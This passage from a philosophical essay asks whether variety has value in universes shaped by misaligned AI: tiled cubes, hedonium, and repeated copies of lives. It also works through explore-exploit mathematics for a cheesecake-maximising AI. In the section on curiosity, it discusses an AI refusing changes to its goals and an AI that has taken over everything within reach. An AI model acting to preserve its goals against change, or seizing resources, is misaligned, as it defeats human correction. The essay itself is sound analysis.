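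Critics have mostly complained that the theory is vague. Wang reports that Simon Hailwood, who wrote a book on Nozick, objects that Nozick never explains in enough detail how unity and diversity fit together. Wang replies that sceptics need a rival criterion for their doubts to have force. Philosophical Disquisitions (2021), a blog that finds the theory intriguing, calls Nozick's defence of it almost too sketchy to criticise. Moore had already raised a more basic objection in 1912 to any theory that measures all value by one factor. He argued that whatever factor we choose, we can improve a world by adding something else instead. Kelly answers that we can weigh love against knowledge, or a forest against a painting, only if they share some property that makes them comparable, much as physicists could balance magnetism against gravity and went on to look for a common account of the forces.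 Even if Kelly is right, the shared property need not be richness.

### The last man and the infosphere

The best-known successor to Moore's two worlds comes from environmental ethics. The philosopher Richard Routley's *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic* (1973) attacks the view that only human interests matter, and argues that some things without feelings have intrinsic value. His example is the last man on Earth. In the version told in The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment*, the man knows that humanity will die with him, and he spends his remaining time painlessly and efficiently killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. He seems to be doing something wrong, although no human will be worse off.

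The example doesn't show that structure matters without minds, because many of the animals are conscious and would have gone on living. Suppose the last man spares the animals and destroys only things that feel nothing and that no animal needs, such as a remote forest of mosses or a cave of crystals. Many people will still disapprove of him, but perhaps only because of what his behaviour reveals about him. In *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (1983), the philosopher Thomas Hill asks what sort of person would destroy nature, and argues that such people tend to lack humility and other traits we admire. On this view, the last man's behaviour can be wrong even if mosses have no value of their own.

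We can test Hill's explanation by supposing that a meteorite, not the man, destroys the cave, so that nobody has behaved badly. Anyone who still thinks the world is worse must value the crystals themselves. Many people will probably find that most of their disapproval has gone. An indifferent AI that turns lifeless rock into cubes falls between the vandal and the meteorite, since it acts on purpose but doesn't have human vices.

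Some philosophers would rule out value without humans by definition. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object that the ordinary meanings of "moral" and "value" contain no such restriction, so a definition that adds one assumes the point in dispute. They are right, but their objection leaves open whether anything would have value without humans.

Luciano Floridi goes further than Routley. In his information ethics, set out most fully in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), everything that exists is an informational object, roughly a structured bundle of data, and has at least a minimal worth just by existing. He calls the whole of reality, seen in this way, the "infosphere". He calls the destruction or impoverishment of informational objects "entropy", as distinct from entropy in physics, and regards it as an evil. He holds that agents ought not to cause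 entropy, ought to prevent and remove it, and ought to help informational objects and the infosphere as a whole flourish. In one of his examples, a bored boy smashes the windscreens of abandoned cars in a scrapyard. Floridi thinks the boy does something wrong even though the cars are of no use to anyone.

Under Floridi's information ethics, it is wrong for an AI to burn the biosphere for fuel, whatever it builds afterwards. The theory is less clear about what should replace the biosphere. Cubes are informational objects too, and so is each grain of the dust they replace. Given the duty to enrich the infosphere, intricate structures are presumably better than cubes, but Floridi gives no scale for measuring how much better.

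Kenneth Himma objected in *There's something about Mary* (2004) that Floridi had not shown why being an informational object should give a thing any moral worth. In *Do we have moral duties towards information objects?* (2008), Philip Brey proposed that lifeless things deserve respect only because of their value to people, which would leave them with no claim to respect in a universe without people. Another objection is that even eating lunch destroys informational objects. Floridi can answer that their worth is minimal and easily overridden. But if a hungry person's needs always override that worth, it may also be too small to matter much in an empty galaxy.

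### Does the person imagining it count as an observer?

Moore asks his readers to imagine a world "as beautiful as you can", and they can hardly do this without enjoying it a little. When they picture a sunset, they picture it from somewhere, as if standing on the beach. So perhaps they prefer the beautiful world only because they have put themselves into it as observers without noticing. The same applies to the filthy world, which Moore fills with whatever is "most disgusting to us", because readers feel real disgust when they imagine it.

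In its strongest form, this objection is that nobody can conceive of an unseen world. George Berkeley argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can think of a tree that no mind is thinking of. The usual reply is that the person imagining the tree is not part of the scene they imagine. A film can show a man alone in the desert, although somebody had to be there to hold the camera. Similarly, a reader can imagine a world that contains no viewers, even though they imagine it from some point of view.

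The psychological version of the objection is harder to answer. On this version, we can conceive of an unseen world but can't trust our verdict on it, because we learned to value beauty in a world where we were always there to enjoy it. Moore could reply that every judgement about value relies on the reactions of the person judging, and that wincing when we picture a prisoner in pain is no reason to doubt that the pain is bad. But the prisoner would feel the pain even if nobody pictured it. Nobody experiences anything in Moore's world, so once we set aside our own reaction, we may have no reason left to value its beauty.

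A better reply would use an example that gives us nothing to picture. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, come close to providing one. In their example, the universe is about to disappear, except for one capsule in which humanity can put three objects that nobody will ever see. Baum and Owe think that a cup, a ball and a shoe would be better than three cups. They recognise that their preference might arise because the objects are the last relics of human civilisation, much as people value Napoleon's hat for its connection with him. So they replace the objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit". These have never existed before, and we know only that they differ from one another. Baum and Owe still prefer one of each, even when a random process fills the capsule.

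Since nobody knows what a blargh looks like, nobody can be enjoying the sight of one. This is probably the best published answer to the claim that we tacitly imagine an observer, and the example closely resembles a comparison between intricate and tiled universes with no minds in them. But people could choose variety as insurance, without caring about variety itself. Suppose each kind of object has a one-in-ten chance of being valuable. Three blarghs then have a 10% chance of including something valuable, while three objects of different kinds have about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³), assuming the chances are independent. The expected number of valuable objects is 0.3 either way, but anyone who wants the best chance of saving at least one should take one of each kind. To rule out this motive, we would have to tell people that each object is worthless on its own and ask again.

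Baum and Owe are also reporting their own intuitions, which they say sometimes differ. They agree that diversity matters little next to other values, but one would use it only to break ties and the other would give it a small weight. On either view, an intricate universe is better than a tiled one when nothing else of value is at stake, but it is not a good substitute for a universe with people in it.

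Their capsule also supports a different kind of structure from Nozick's. A blargh, a criftula and a dombit don't need to have anything in common, so the capsule's contents have variety without unity. For very large collections, Baum and Owe are somewhat drawn to a middle ground between monotony and mess, but they suspect that this preference is aesthetic, or that human minds can't take in so much variety. On the whole, they think more variety is better. To allow some pattern, though, they would choose a hundred objects of 80 to 90 types instead of a hundred, so that some types occur more often than others.

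### Whether beauty and unity are human standards

Moore did not think beauty was a matter of taste. If it were simply what pleases humans, a universe made without regard to anything human could be beautiful only by luck. In the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he suggests defining the beautiful as that of which "the admiring contemplation is good in itself". An alien reef would then be beautiful if it would be good for some mind to admire it, whether or not any human would enjoy the sight. This definition makes beauty independent of particular people's feelings, but it still refers to a possible observer, even when there is no actual one.

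It also leaves us with little idea of which alien things are beautiful. Moore thinks that if a considerable number of people find an earthly object beautiful, it probably has some beautiful quality. No such agreement exists about structures that serve the drives of a misaligned AI. We can't rely on complexity instead, because although Moore holds that most beautiful things are complex wholes, he also holds that no single characteristic makes everything that has it beautiful. And cubes are beautiful too if it would be good for some mind to admire them.

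Nozick measures unity relative to a set of relations, so although unity seems less dependent on taste, something still has to determine which relations count. In his example, the grooves of a gramophone record correspond exactly to the sounds of the music, so in one sense the two have the same structure. Yet the music may be highly unified while the record, as a physical object, is just a disc with a wavy scratch in it, because the relations that unify the notes are important among sounds and the matching relations among the grooves are not important among physical objects. An AI's structures could be like records nobody will ever play. If the relations that count are the ones that stand out to a listener, there is no fact about how unified a universe without listeners is, except from the standpoint of listeners elsewhere.

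A defender of Kelly could measure the unity of an explanation by how short a program it takes, which wouldn't depend on a listener or on human preferences. But the same measure ranks computer-generated static among the richest things in the universe. Blurring the static removes the problem only if we choose a scale, and humans would naturally choose the one at which their eyes and hands work. It seems hard to find a measure that agrees with human judgements without depending on them.

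A human standard can still apply where there are no humans. People invented the metre, but Everest would be just as many metres high if everyone died. Nozick similarly thought that people choose that there be values, as they may have brought numbers into existence, but don't choose what the values are like, any more than they choose which numbers are prime. On such a view, we can judge now that an empty forest would be better than an empty car park, and that judgement would still hold if humans died out.

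This defense works better for Moore's world than for the AI's. Moore fills his world with the earthly things his readers most admire. An AI's structures come from drives no human shares, so by a human standard they would have value only where they happened to resemble something people admire, such as a coral reef or a fugue. An intricate universe might contain many such resemblances and a universe of cubes almost none, which is a reason to slightly prefer the intricate one, but only because parts of it would suit human taste.

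## One perfect moment repeated across the galaxies

An AI might share nearly all human values and still produce a tiled universe. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, as far out in space as it can reach. The resulting universe is a form of hedonium, full of enjoyment but without the variety of Soares's puppet galaxies, where there was nobody to enjoy anything.

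Yudkowsky thinks a future that repeats one perfect moment across the galaxies would be worth almost nothing. He argues that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one of them can be enough to make the future "null". In a companion example, a mind has the feelings that people enjoy without their connection to anything real, so it keeps feeling that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In another, a mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody savours them.

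Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) suggests a way to test whether the repeated moment's value is really "null". The essay, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series about how far a civilisation that survives might fall short of its potential. They use gambles to compare the value of futures. A great future is more than twice as good as a lesser one if a 50–50 gamble between the great future and extinction is better than the lesser one for certain. So anyone who thinks the repeated moment is worth nothing should give up galaxies of joy for a one-in-a-million chance of a varied civilisation, with extinction otherwise. Someone who would take the gamble at 10% but not at 1% thinks the repeated moment is worth between 1% and 10% as much as the varied civilisation, which is a terrible loss but still leaves some value.

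Moorhouse and MacAskill also explain how a single flaw could remove most of a future's value. Suppose that value is the product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future of happy, free clones might score 1 for happiness, 1 for freedom and 0.01 for diversity, so its value would be 0.01. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Multiplying the factors makes Yudkowsky's claim coherent, but doesn't establish that diversity is one of them.

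### Which novelty counts

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) puts boredom alongside sympathy and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities. Yudkowsky accepts some repetition, since nobody would want to get bored with breathing or with obeying the same laws of physics every day. But he thinks playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever should be boring, even if the pixels were slightly recoloured each time.

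Yudkowsky's test is whether an activity gives us insights we didn't already have. Breathing fails the test, so he exempts very low-level and very high-level activities. Low-level ones, such as breathing and cell division, have so few possible variations that we couldn't avoid repeating them, and everything more interesting depends on them. High-level ones, such as thinking, stay the same but leave an immense range of things to think about. A physicist who got tired of changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and started believing an internet forum instead, would be looking for novelty in the wrong place. He thinks we should look for it at the levels in between.

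He uses a conscious chess computer to illustrate the danger of looking at too high a level. Every game seems different to it until it gains access to its own program and sees the same code evaluating positions and sorting moves every time. He admits to a small, unreasonable fear that understanding intelligence completely would spoil everything for him in the same way. He proposes that we not get bored at some levels of introspection, just as we already don't get bored of breathing.

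The test works well on some of the earlier examples. Titanium cubes with different serial numbers are like recoloured pixels, and there is nothing to learn from successive screens of random static, though no two are alike. But the result depends on who is learning. One commenter asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another contrasted people who have fun playing Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the new Final Fantasy. The commenter asked whether, if ever more complex fun uses ever more energy, it wouldn't be fair to divide the resources in half and let the Mario Kart players make their share last longer.

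Yudkowsky says he is describing how boredom should work in the long run, and that the emotion we have now is probably cruder. That answers the factual complaint, but he still needs a reason to prefer his kind of boredom to the Mario Kart player's. He can't appeal to its usefulness, because he argues that we now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, even if we evolved boredom because exploring helped our ancestors. People likewise enjoy sex while using birth control. An AI that explores only as a means to other goals might stop when exploring no longer helps it reach them.

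### Aliens who are bored by different things

Some of Yudkowsky's aliens get bored less easily than we do, and a slightly different shade of pixel is enough to keep them entertained. Their civilisation seems endlessly varied to them, though a human visitor sees everyone doing the same thing. Other aliens get bored more easily than we do. They might look at one day of one human's life and ignore the rest of humanity, because every other day would seem like more of the same. We would find their civilisation needlessly chaotic, since they wouldn't play any game long enough to get good at it. The first kind of alien would presumably find us chaotic too, because we move on from games before seeing them in every colour.

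Aliens with no desire for novelty might all play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever discovered, perhaps while unconscious AIs searched for a better one. If they didn't fear a simple and repetitive life, they might turn themselves into hedonium. Yudkowsky thinks two species would find each other worth visiting only if they got bored in similar ways. If they did, each new piece of alien art would seem skilfully made and unlike the last.

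These aliens make it harder to believe that sameness removes all value. If we called the pixel-lovers' civilisation worthless because it all looks alike to us, the strict aliens could say the same about ours. We would reply that our lives are going well whatever the strict aliens think. The pixel-lovers could give the same reply, and from a cosmopolitan standpoint it seems a good one.

### Whether a copy adds anything

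Nobody in a universe of copies needs to be bored. Each mind could have the wonderful moment for the first time, learn something new from it, and be delighted. The moment would be novel to every mind by Yudkowsky's test. The universe would lack variety *between* minds, and we may not be able to learn much about that lack from the boredom we feel within our own lives.

Classical utilitarians, who judge an outcome by its total pleasure minus its total pain, think such a universe lacks nothing. To them, a moment of joy is equally good no matter who has it or how many others have had it before. A reader of Forethought's newsletter wrote that, seen impartially, one more happy person is always a cause for delight, even in a universe already full of similar minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that anyone who adds up value this way should find the arrangement of matter that produces the most value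 per unit of resources and repeat it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

One objection is that the copies don't have separate experiences. On this view, which Bostrom (2006) calls Unification in *Quantity of experience*, two brains in exactly the same state produce a single experience. If so, all the galaxies of hedonium contain only one moment of joy, and the AI wasted the resources it used on every copy after the first.

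Bostrom defends the opposite view, Duplication, partly by considering pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no agony, and torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. Whether your brain produced experience would also depend on which states other brains had been in, however far away. It might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34. The only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who used it to argue that there is only one person in all conscious life.

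Bostrom imagines a computer built of copper wires that runs a conscious program. He slides a sheet of insulation along the length of every wire, then moves the two halves apart, leaving two computers and two streams of experience. Separating halves that are already insulated can't create a mind, so the second stream must begin when the insulation goes in. An AI that wanted as much hedonium as possible would therefore have a reason to slice its wires as thinly as it could, because each slice would double the joy without changing what any circuit does.

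Bostrom's case against Unification is convincing, but he shows only how many experiences there are. Someone could agree that a thousand copies have a thousand experiences and still think the last is worth less than the first.

### What a thousand copies are worth

Both views fit one formula. Let w be the welfare of a given kind of life, n the number of copies of it, and g a function that converts the number of copies into a weight, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Then

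value of a world = the sum, over all kinds of life, of w × g(n).

If g(n) = n, every copy counts in full, and the formula gives the classical utilitarian total. If g flattens out, each further copy adds less. Unification combined with classical utilitarianism is the extreme case, where g(n) = 1 for any number of copies.

| World | g(n) = n | g(n) = √n | g(n) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of a life worth 100 | 100,000 | About 3,160 | 100 |
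| 10 kinds of life worth 100, with 100 copies of each | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 different lives worth 90 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

The copies are worth more under the linear function, because each of them is slightly better off. Under the square root, the varied lives are worth 28 times as much as the copies. But the square root discounts copies too steeply for most people who value variety. If a life is worth 100, the second copy adds 41 and the thousandth adds less than 2, so a thousand different lives worth 4 each would be better than a thousand copies of that life.

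A gentler curve avoids this. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that MacAskill wrote after work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, proposes that near-duplicates add almost their full value until there are a great many of them, and that their total value has a ceiling. One illustrative curve is g(n) = n / (1 + n/N), with N equal to a trillion. On this curve, a thousand copies of the life worth 100 have a total value of just under 100,000, which is more than that of the thousand different lives. The varied world is worth more only when each world has more than about 111 billion lives. So people can think that a second happy clone is nearly as good as the first and still object to filling galaxies with them.

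One flaw in the formula is that a thousand lives differing only in the colour of a wall count as a thousand kinds, so the world scores 100,000 whatever g is. In the follow-up post to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill makes the same objection to Unification. Its best possible future would be a huge number of almost identical lives with trivial details changed, which is not what people who dislike hedonium have in mind.

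His own theory therefore arranges kinds of experience in a landscape, with similar ones close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, and an area that is already bright gains little from more light. A toy version has nine spots, each worth at most 1. A world with only one kind of experience lights at most six spots, however many copies it has, so its value stays below 6, while a world with a mixture can approach 9.

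The distances in this landscape serve the same role as Yudkowsky's middle level, and someone has to choose them. MacAskill acknowledges this and, for now, treats them as whatever structure gives plausible verdicts. He leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could replace that structure. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the idea of a map of experiences that can be measured and scored. It argues that variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about. On that view, an AI that made one happy mind for every point on the map would leave out the discovery that makes variety valuable.

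### What could settle the shape of the curve

MacAskill himself gives an argument for the copies. If we take the thousand different lives, each worth 90, and raise each to 100 without changing what kind of life it is, everyone gains, so the world must be better. Suppose the value of a world depends only on how many lives it has at each level of welfare. Then replacing all these lives with copies of one life worth 100 changes nothing, so the copies are better than the original varied lives. Anyone who prefers variety has to reject that assumption about value, as MacAskill does, so the argument helps locate the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

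MacAskill's best argument for variety starts with a single life. Suppose you could live extraordinarily long without getting bored. He expects most people would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over repeating the best one for ever. Utilitarians don't usually think the boundaries between people matter much, so if variety is good within a life, they should want it across lives too. A forum post, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, uses a similar analogy but emphasizes that simple addition works well at ordinary scales. Two years at a happiness of 1 are obviously better than one year at 1.01, which fits a curve that starts out almost straight.

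The trouble with the analogy is that a person who chooses a varied life gets to live it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to MacAskill that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes someone worse off and benefits nobody. *The reified referent* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this objection with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one of them has a foot massage and the other eats a wonderful meal. In the second, both eat the meal. The experiences are all equally good, so neither person has any reason to switch worlds, and if the first world is better, it isn't better for either of them.

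MacAskill answers that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, and that if such claims are illegitimate, then art, knowledge and nature can't have value of their own either. *The reified referent* accepts that consequence, even for truth. But its author is troubled by another case, in which the people in the sealed rooms have welfare of 2 and 10 in one world, and 6 each in another. Many would prefer the equal world, though nobody in either ever feels the inequality. Nobody feels the total either, but the author replies that adding up welfare at least counts only things that somebody feels. That distinction is fair, but a believer in equality has already rejected it.

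Pain is a better test case. If the square root applied to suffering, preventing the thousandth identical torture would matter less than 2% as much as preventing the first. That is almost as hard to believe as Unification, and for the same reason. A gentler curve would have the same problem at larger numbers. MacAskill calls this the problem of "cheap suffering" and regards the difficulties with very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. He could say that the badness of pain adds up in full while the value of joy levels off. But then enough suffering would outweigh any amount of joy, and we might have to devote ourselves to preventing minuscule chances of the worst outcomes. He would also have to explain why repetition reduces the value of joy but not the badness of agony.

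Bostrom thinks it quite likely that the universe is infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. He uses this against Unification, which would then imply that we can never cause any new pain or pleasure. The same point raises another problem for a function g that levels off, because every kind of human experience may already have reached its ceiling in parts of the universe we will never see. MacAskill admits that this may be our situation, but he would rather say that further copies add an infinitesimal amount than that they add nothing.

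These arguments favour the linear function, or something close to it, for any number of copies we can picture. They are less decisive for billions of galaxies, where the case against copies rests on intuitions about numbers too large to picture.

### An interesting world against a happy one

A recent essay on LessWrong argues that people care about how interesting a world is, as well as how happy it is. The author gives the example of a video game cheat code for invincibility, which sounds fun but soon ruins the game. In the main thought experiment, one world contains a hundred thousand monks in the highest state of meditative bliss, and nothing ever happens there. In the other, trillions of people live across a galaxy full of political intrigue, love, betrayal, war and great art. It also has slavery and misery, and the average life is barely better than neutral. The author thinks most people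 would prefer the second world to exist, even if they wouldn't choose to live there.

The comparison is a poor test, because the second world has at least ten million times as many people. If a monk's life is worth 100 and the average life in the turbulent galaxy is worth 0.01, then 100,000 monks' lives total 10 million and a trillion galactic lives total 10 billion. A classical utilitarian would also choose the galaxy, without caring whether it was interesting. To test the author's claim, we would need to compare the galaxy with a trillion monks, and I suspect many readers would then change their minds.

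We also tend to imagine the turbulent galaxy as if we were reading a novel about it. The essay acknowledges this problem, admitting that a person in a torture chamber doesn't care how creative the torturer is. Interest is a luxury, and if people are separate beings, some of them enjoy it while others do the suffering that produces it. The essay also includes a rebuttal in which a chatbot, writing in the style of Dennett, dismisses interestingness as a flattering name for a bundle of evolved preferences, such as novelty-seeking and an appetite for stories. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because our liking for pleasure also evolved.

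*The reified referent* raises a different worry, that people who value variety may be tempted to widen the range of feelings from agony to ecstasy, and so risk more severe suffering. But variety doesn't require misery, since the thousand different lives worth 90 are all very good. The LessWrong essay is about how much happiness we should give up for interest, and variety that brings a lot of suffering can look bad even if variety itself is worth something.

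### Variety of what?

In the formula for repeated lives, variety is worthless by itself. If w is zero for every kind of thing in a universe, the total is zero however many kinds there are. That is the right result only if variety matters solely as variety of something good. Someone who disagrees, as Baum and Owe do when they prefer three different unknown objects to three of the same, would have to add another term:

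value = the sum of w × g(n) + δ × D,

where D is the number of different kinds of thing and δ is a small positive number.

Imagined hells are a good test for δ. MacAskill describes a Diverse Hell, where everyone suffers a distinctive torture, and a Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the Diverse Hell's worst-off inhabitant. If the example is changed so that all the tortures are equally bad, the Diverse Hell should be better in at least one respect if variety is good by itself. MacAskill has a weak intuition that it is worse. Others think the variety makes no difference, and hardly anyone seems to regard it as a consolation. We might be too horrified to notice a very small preference for variety, but these intuitions are still evidence that variety adds no value of its own.

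The arguments for variety mostly concern things that are already good. MacAskill points out that the first *David* was worth more than its replicas, and that it is sad if nobody ever has some wonderful moment because all the resources went to repeating a slightly better one. Neither point has much force if the statue is instead a lump of clay, or the moment leaves people indifferent.

If δ is zero, hedonium is better than the puppet shows, because one kind of joy repeated across the galaxies has positive value even when g flattens out sharply, while an endless variety of things that nobody feels has none. Yudkowsky would call both universes null, but only the hedonium universe contains anyone who is happy.

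The value of a tiled universe may depend mostly on the size of the tile. A reader of MacAskill's post suggested that if good lives need relationships with people unlike oneself, the smallest tile worth copying might be a whole community, and that repeatedly copying an improved Earth is "not obviously worse than a more pluralistic world". Everyone on those Earths would have a varied life among varied people, and the repetition would exist only between planets that have no contact with each other. If that universe seems to lack very little, then people probably dislike the repeated moment mainly because each mind experiences so little, and much less because there are so many copies.

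## The search for the best cheesecake, and what follows it

A mind without boredom might repeat one wonderful moment forever, but perhaps a very intelligent mind needs boredom. An AI has to learn about the world to reach its goals, and it can't learn much by repeating the same thing. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would value novelty and variety, whatever else it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

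Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to make the plausible candidates and try them. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one of them in its first million years, never trying exactly the same cheesecake twice. Once further improvement looked negligible, it would switch all at once, turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and eat that until the end of time. Yudkowsky and Soares call this example simplified and expect the preferences of real AIs to be "wildly complex". The example doesn't show whether an AI with many goals would also settle into a few patterns.

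### Curiosity and the value of information

The cheesecake AI investigates a great deal without being curious. A curiosity drive is a terminal goal of finding things out, so an agent with one wants the answer even if it will never use it. An agent without this drive can still calculate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do at its other goals if it learns something. It lists the possible answers, works out what it would gain by acting on each, averages those gains weighted by probability, and compares the result with what it would give up to find out.

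Suppose the AI's best recipe so far scores 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and an untried recipe is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. Trying the new recipe takes a whole galaxy, which would score 0.5 on average instead of 0.99, an expected loss of 0.49. The new recipe has a 1% chance of being better, by an average of 0.005 if it is, so the expected gain is 0.00005 for every galaxy still to be filled. That adds up to 50 if a million galaxies are left, so the AI should try the recipe, but only 0.05 if a thousand are left, so it should stop. An AI with a curiosity drive would want to know how the new recipe tasted in either case.

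Some discoveries seem too unpredictable for this method. Someone who idly digs at an odd-looking patch of soil might find buried treasure that no calculation would have told them to expect. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can think of such cases because they already know that investigating odd things is sometimes worthwhile. An AI could learn the same lesson from past discoveries and adopt a policy such as always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom, but digging up discoloured soil only when that takes few resources. It could also revise its policy much faster than evolution revises instincts. Human curiosity doesn't always favour useful explanations, since people were satisfied for a very long time with the belief that an angry Thor caused lightning, and the far more useful true explanation often bores students.

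The AI would also have little reason to acquire a curiosity drive. Yudkowsky and Soares compare acquiring one to taking a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to get into cars, but someone on the drug might stand there opening and closing the door instead of driving to the shops. An AI that wants only titanium cubes could correctly predict that changing its goals would make it happy, but it would still refuse because the change would mean fewer cubes.

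They add that even an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with the more efficient calculation. This is less convincing, because the argument about cubes also works in reverse. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would predict that the change would lead to fewer discoveries, and refuse it. A curious AI would probably agree to the change only if its curiosity were a habit it didn't endorse on reflection.

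Humans may have gone through the opposite process. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that people may have come to value seeking information for its own sake, much as Yudkowsky thinks they did with novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models might also come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake. They still think the pure calculation is the most likely outcome, and they are more confident that an AI's version of curiosity wouldn't closely resemble ours.

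### How many recipes to try

To decide how long to search, the AI has to balance exploring against exploiting. In the textbook example, a player faces a row of levers that pay different amounts and doesn't have time to pull them all. Each new lever might be the best yet, but trying it means giving up a pull of the best lever so far. The player should explore for a while, learn how much the payouts vary, and then stick with one lever until time runs out.

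David and Shimkin (2014), in *Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits with Unknown Value Distribution*, analysed a version that closely fits the cheesecakes. There are far too many levers to try them all, one pull reveals a lever's exact reward, and the player can always go back to the best lever found so far.

Suppose the AI has N galaxies and uses a single recipe in each. The recipes' tastiness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The AI decides in advance to try k recipes, one galaxy each, and to use the tastiest one in the other N − k galaxies.

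If it had known a perfect recipe from the start, its total score would have been N. It falls short of this partly because the trial galaxies score only 0.5 on average, which loses k/2. The winner also isn't quite perfect. If we mark the k scores as points on a line from 0 to 1, they divide it into k + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the highest score is on average 1/(k + 1) below 1. Each of the remaining N − k galaxies loses that much. Therefore

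expected loss = k/2 + (N − k)/(k + 1).

One more trial adds 1/2 to the first term and subtracts about N/k² from the second. The loss is smallest when these two amounts are equal, which happens when k is about √(2N), or roughly 44,700 trials for a billion galaxies.

| Recipes tried | Lost on the trials | Lost because the winner is imperfect | Total loss, in galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9,900,989 | 9,901,039 |
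| 1,000 | 500 | 999,000 | 999,500 |
| 44,720 | 22,360 | 22,360 | 44,720 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 999 | 500,999 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 0 | 500,000,000 |

With the best number of trials, the AI loses only 0.0045% of the most it could have had, and more than 99.99% of its galaxies hold repeats of earlier recipes. If it tried a new recipe in every galaxy, it would lose half.

Using a whole galaxy to test each recipe is wasteful, and smaller tests make the result more lopsided. If the AI divided each galaxy into a billion portions, it would have 10^18 portions and should try about 1.4 billion recipes. That would use up only 1.4 galaxies, close to the single galaxy in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

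Yudkowsky had already made the argument about paperclips in *In Praise of Boredom*. The AI puts some of its resources into thinking of better ways to harvest matter and make paperclips, and meanwhile uses the best methods it has found. As further thinking yields less, it spends more of its time making paperclips. The search fades out instead of stopping suddenly, but the universe ends up much the same. He also wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to exploit a discovery. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which a trial was worth making with a million galaxies left but not with a thousand.

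### What would prolong the search

The sum makes several assumptions:

- The AI knows how many galaxies it will have, and fixes the number of trials in advance.
- One trial reveals a recipe's score exactly, and says nothing about other recipes.
- Scores are spread evenly up to a fixed maximum.
- Scores never change.
- The AI cares only about total tastiness.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these approximate results for a billion galaxies.

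| Change | Galaxies spent on trials | Galaxies holding repeats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44,700 | 99.996% |
| The AI can stop whenever it likes | 31,600 on average | 99.997% |
| Only one recipe in a billion scores above 0.9 | 21 million | 98% |
| No maximum, and the chance of beating a score s falls as e^(−s) | 54 million | 95% |
| No maximum, and the chance of beating a score s falls as 1/s² | 333 million | 67% |
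| All scores change after every 1,000 galaxies | 44 million | 96% |
| A recipe never used before earns a bonus of 0.4 | 100,000 | 99.99% |
| A recipe never used before earns a bonus above 0.5 | All of them | None |

However rare excellent recipes are, the share of galaxies worth spending on trials shrinks towards zero as the number of galaxies, N, grows. In the third row, the chance that a recipe comes within x of perfect is x⁹, instead of x as in the original sum. David and Shimkin show that if this chance is proportional to x^β, the smallest possible loss grows roughly as N^(β/(β + 1)). The exponent is always less than 1, so the loss grows more slowly than the number of galaxies.

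Designs that can be improved without limit make a bigger difference. If an occasional recipe is vastly better than anything before it, as in the fifth row, the AI should spend a third of its galaxies looking for one. If each new recipe were reliably better than the last, no galaxy would need to repeat another. There are only finitely many ways to make a cheesecake of a fixed size, so the improvements would eventually end, but perhaps not before the AI ran out of galaxies.

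A changing environment can keep the search going forever. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines a class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning. If the best recipe changes after every thousand galaxies, the AI has to search again each time, though 96% of its galaxies still hold repeats. One LessWrong commenter expects competition between minds to cause enough change that constant learning, and therefore boredom, is necessary. This may be true of a universe with many rival AIs, but an AI that has taken over everything within reach has no rivals left unless it meets aliens.

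*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, points out that limited computing power may force an algorithm to keep adapting even when its environment stays the same. That seems unlikely to matter here, because a superintelligence could easily remember one recipe.

The AI might also not know how many galaxies it will reach. In *Two-Target Algorithms for Infinite-Armed Bandits with Bernoulli Rewards*, Bonald and Proutière studied a harder problem in which each trial gives only a success or a failure. When the player doesn't know how long the game will last, their method never settles on one option, because an option that looked good enough early may fail a stricter test later. But the number of options it has tried after n steps grows no faster than about √n. That allows about 31,600 options by the billionth step and a million by the trillionth, so new options become rarer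 over time.

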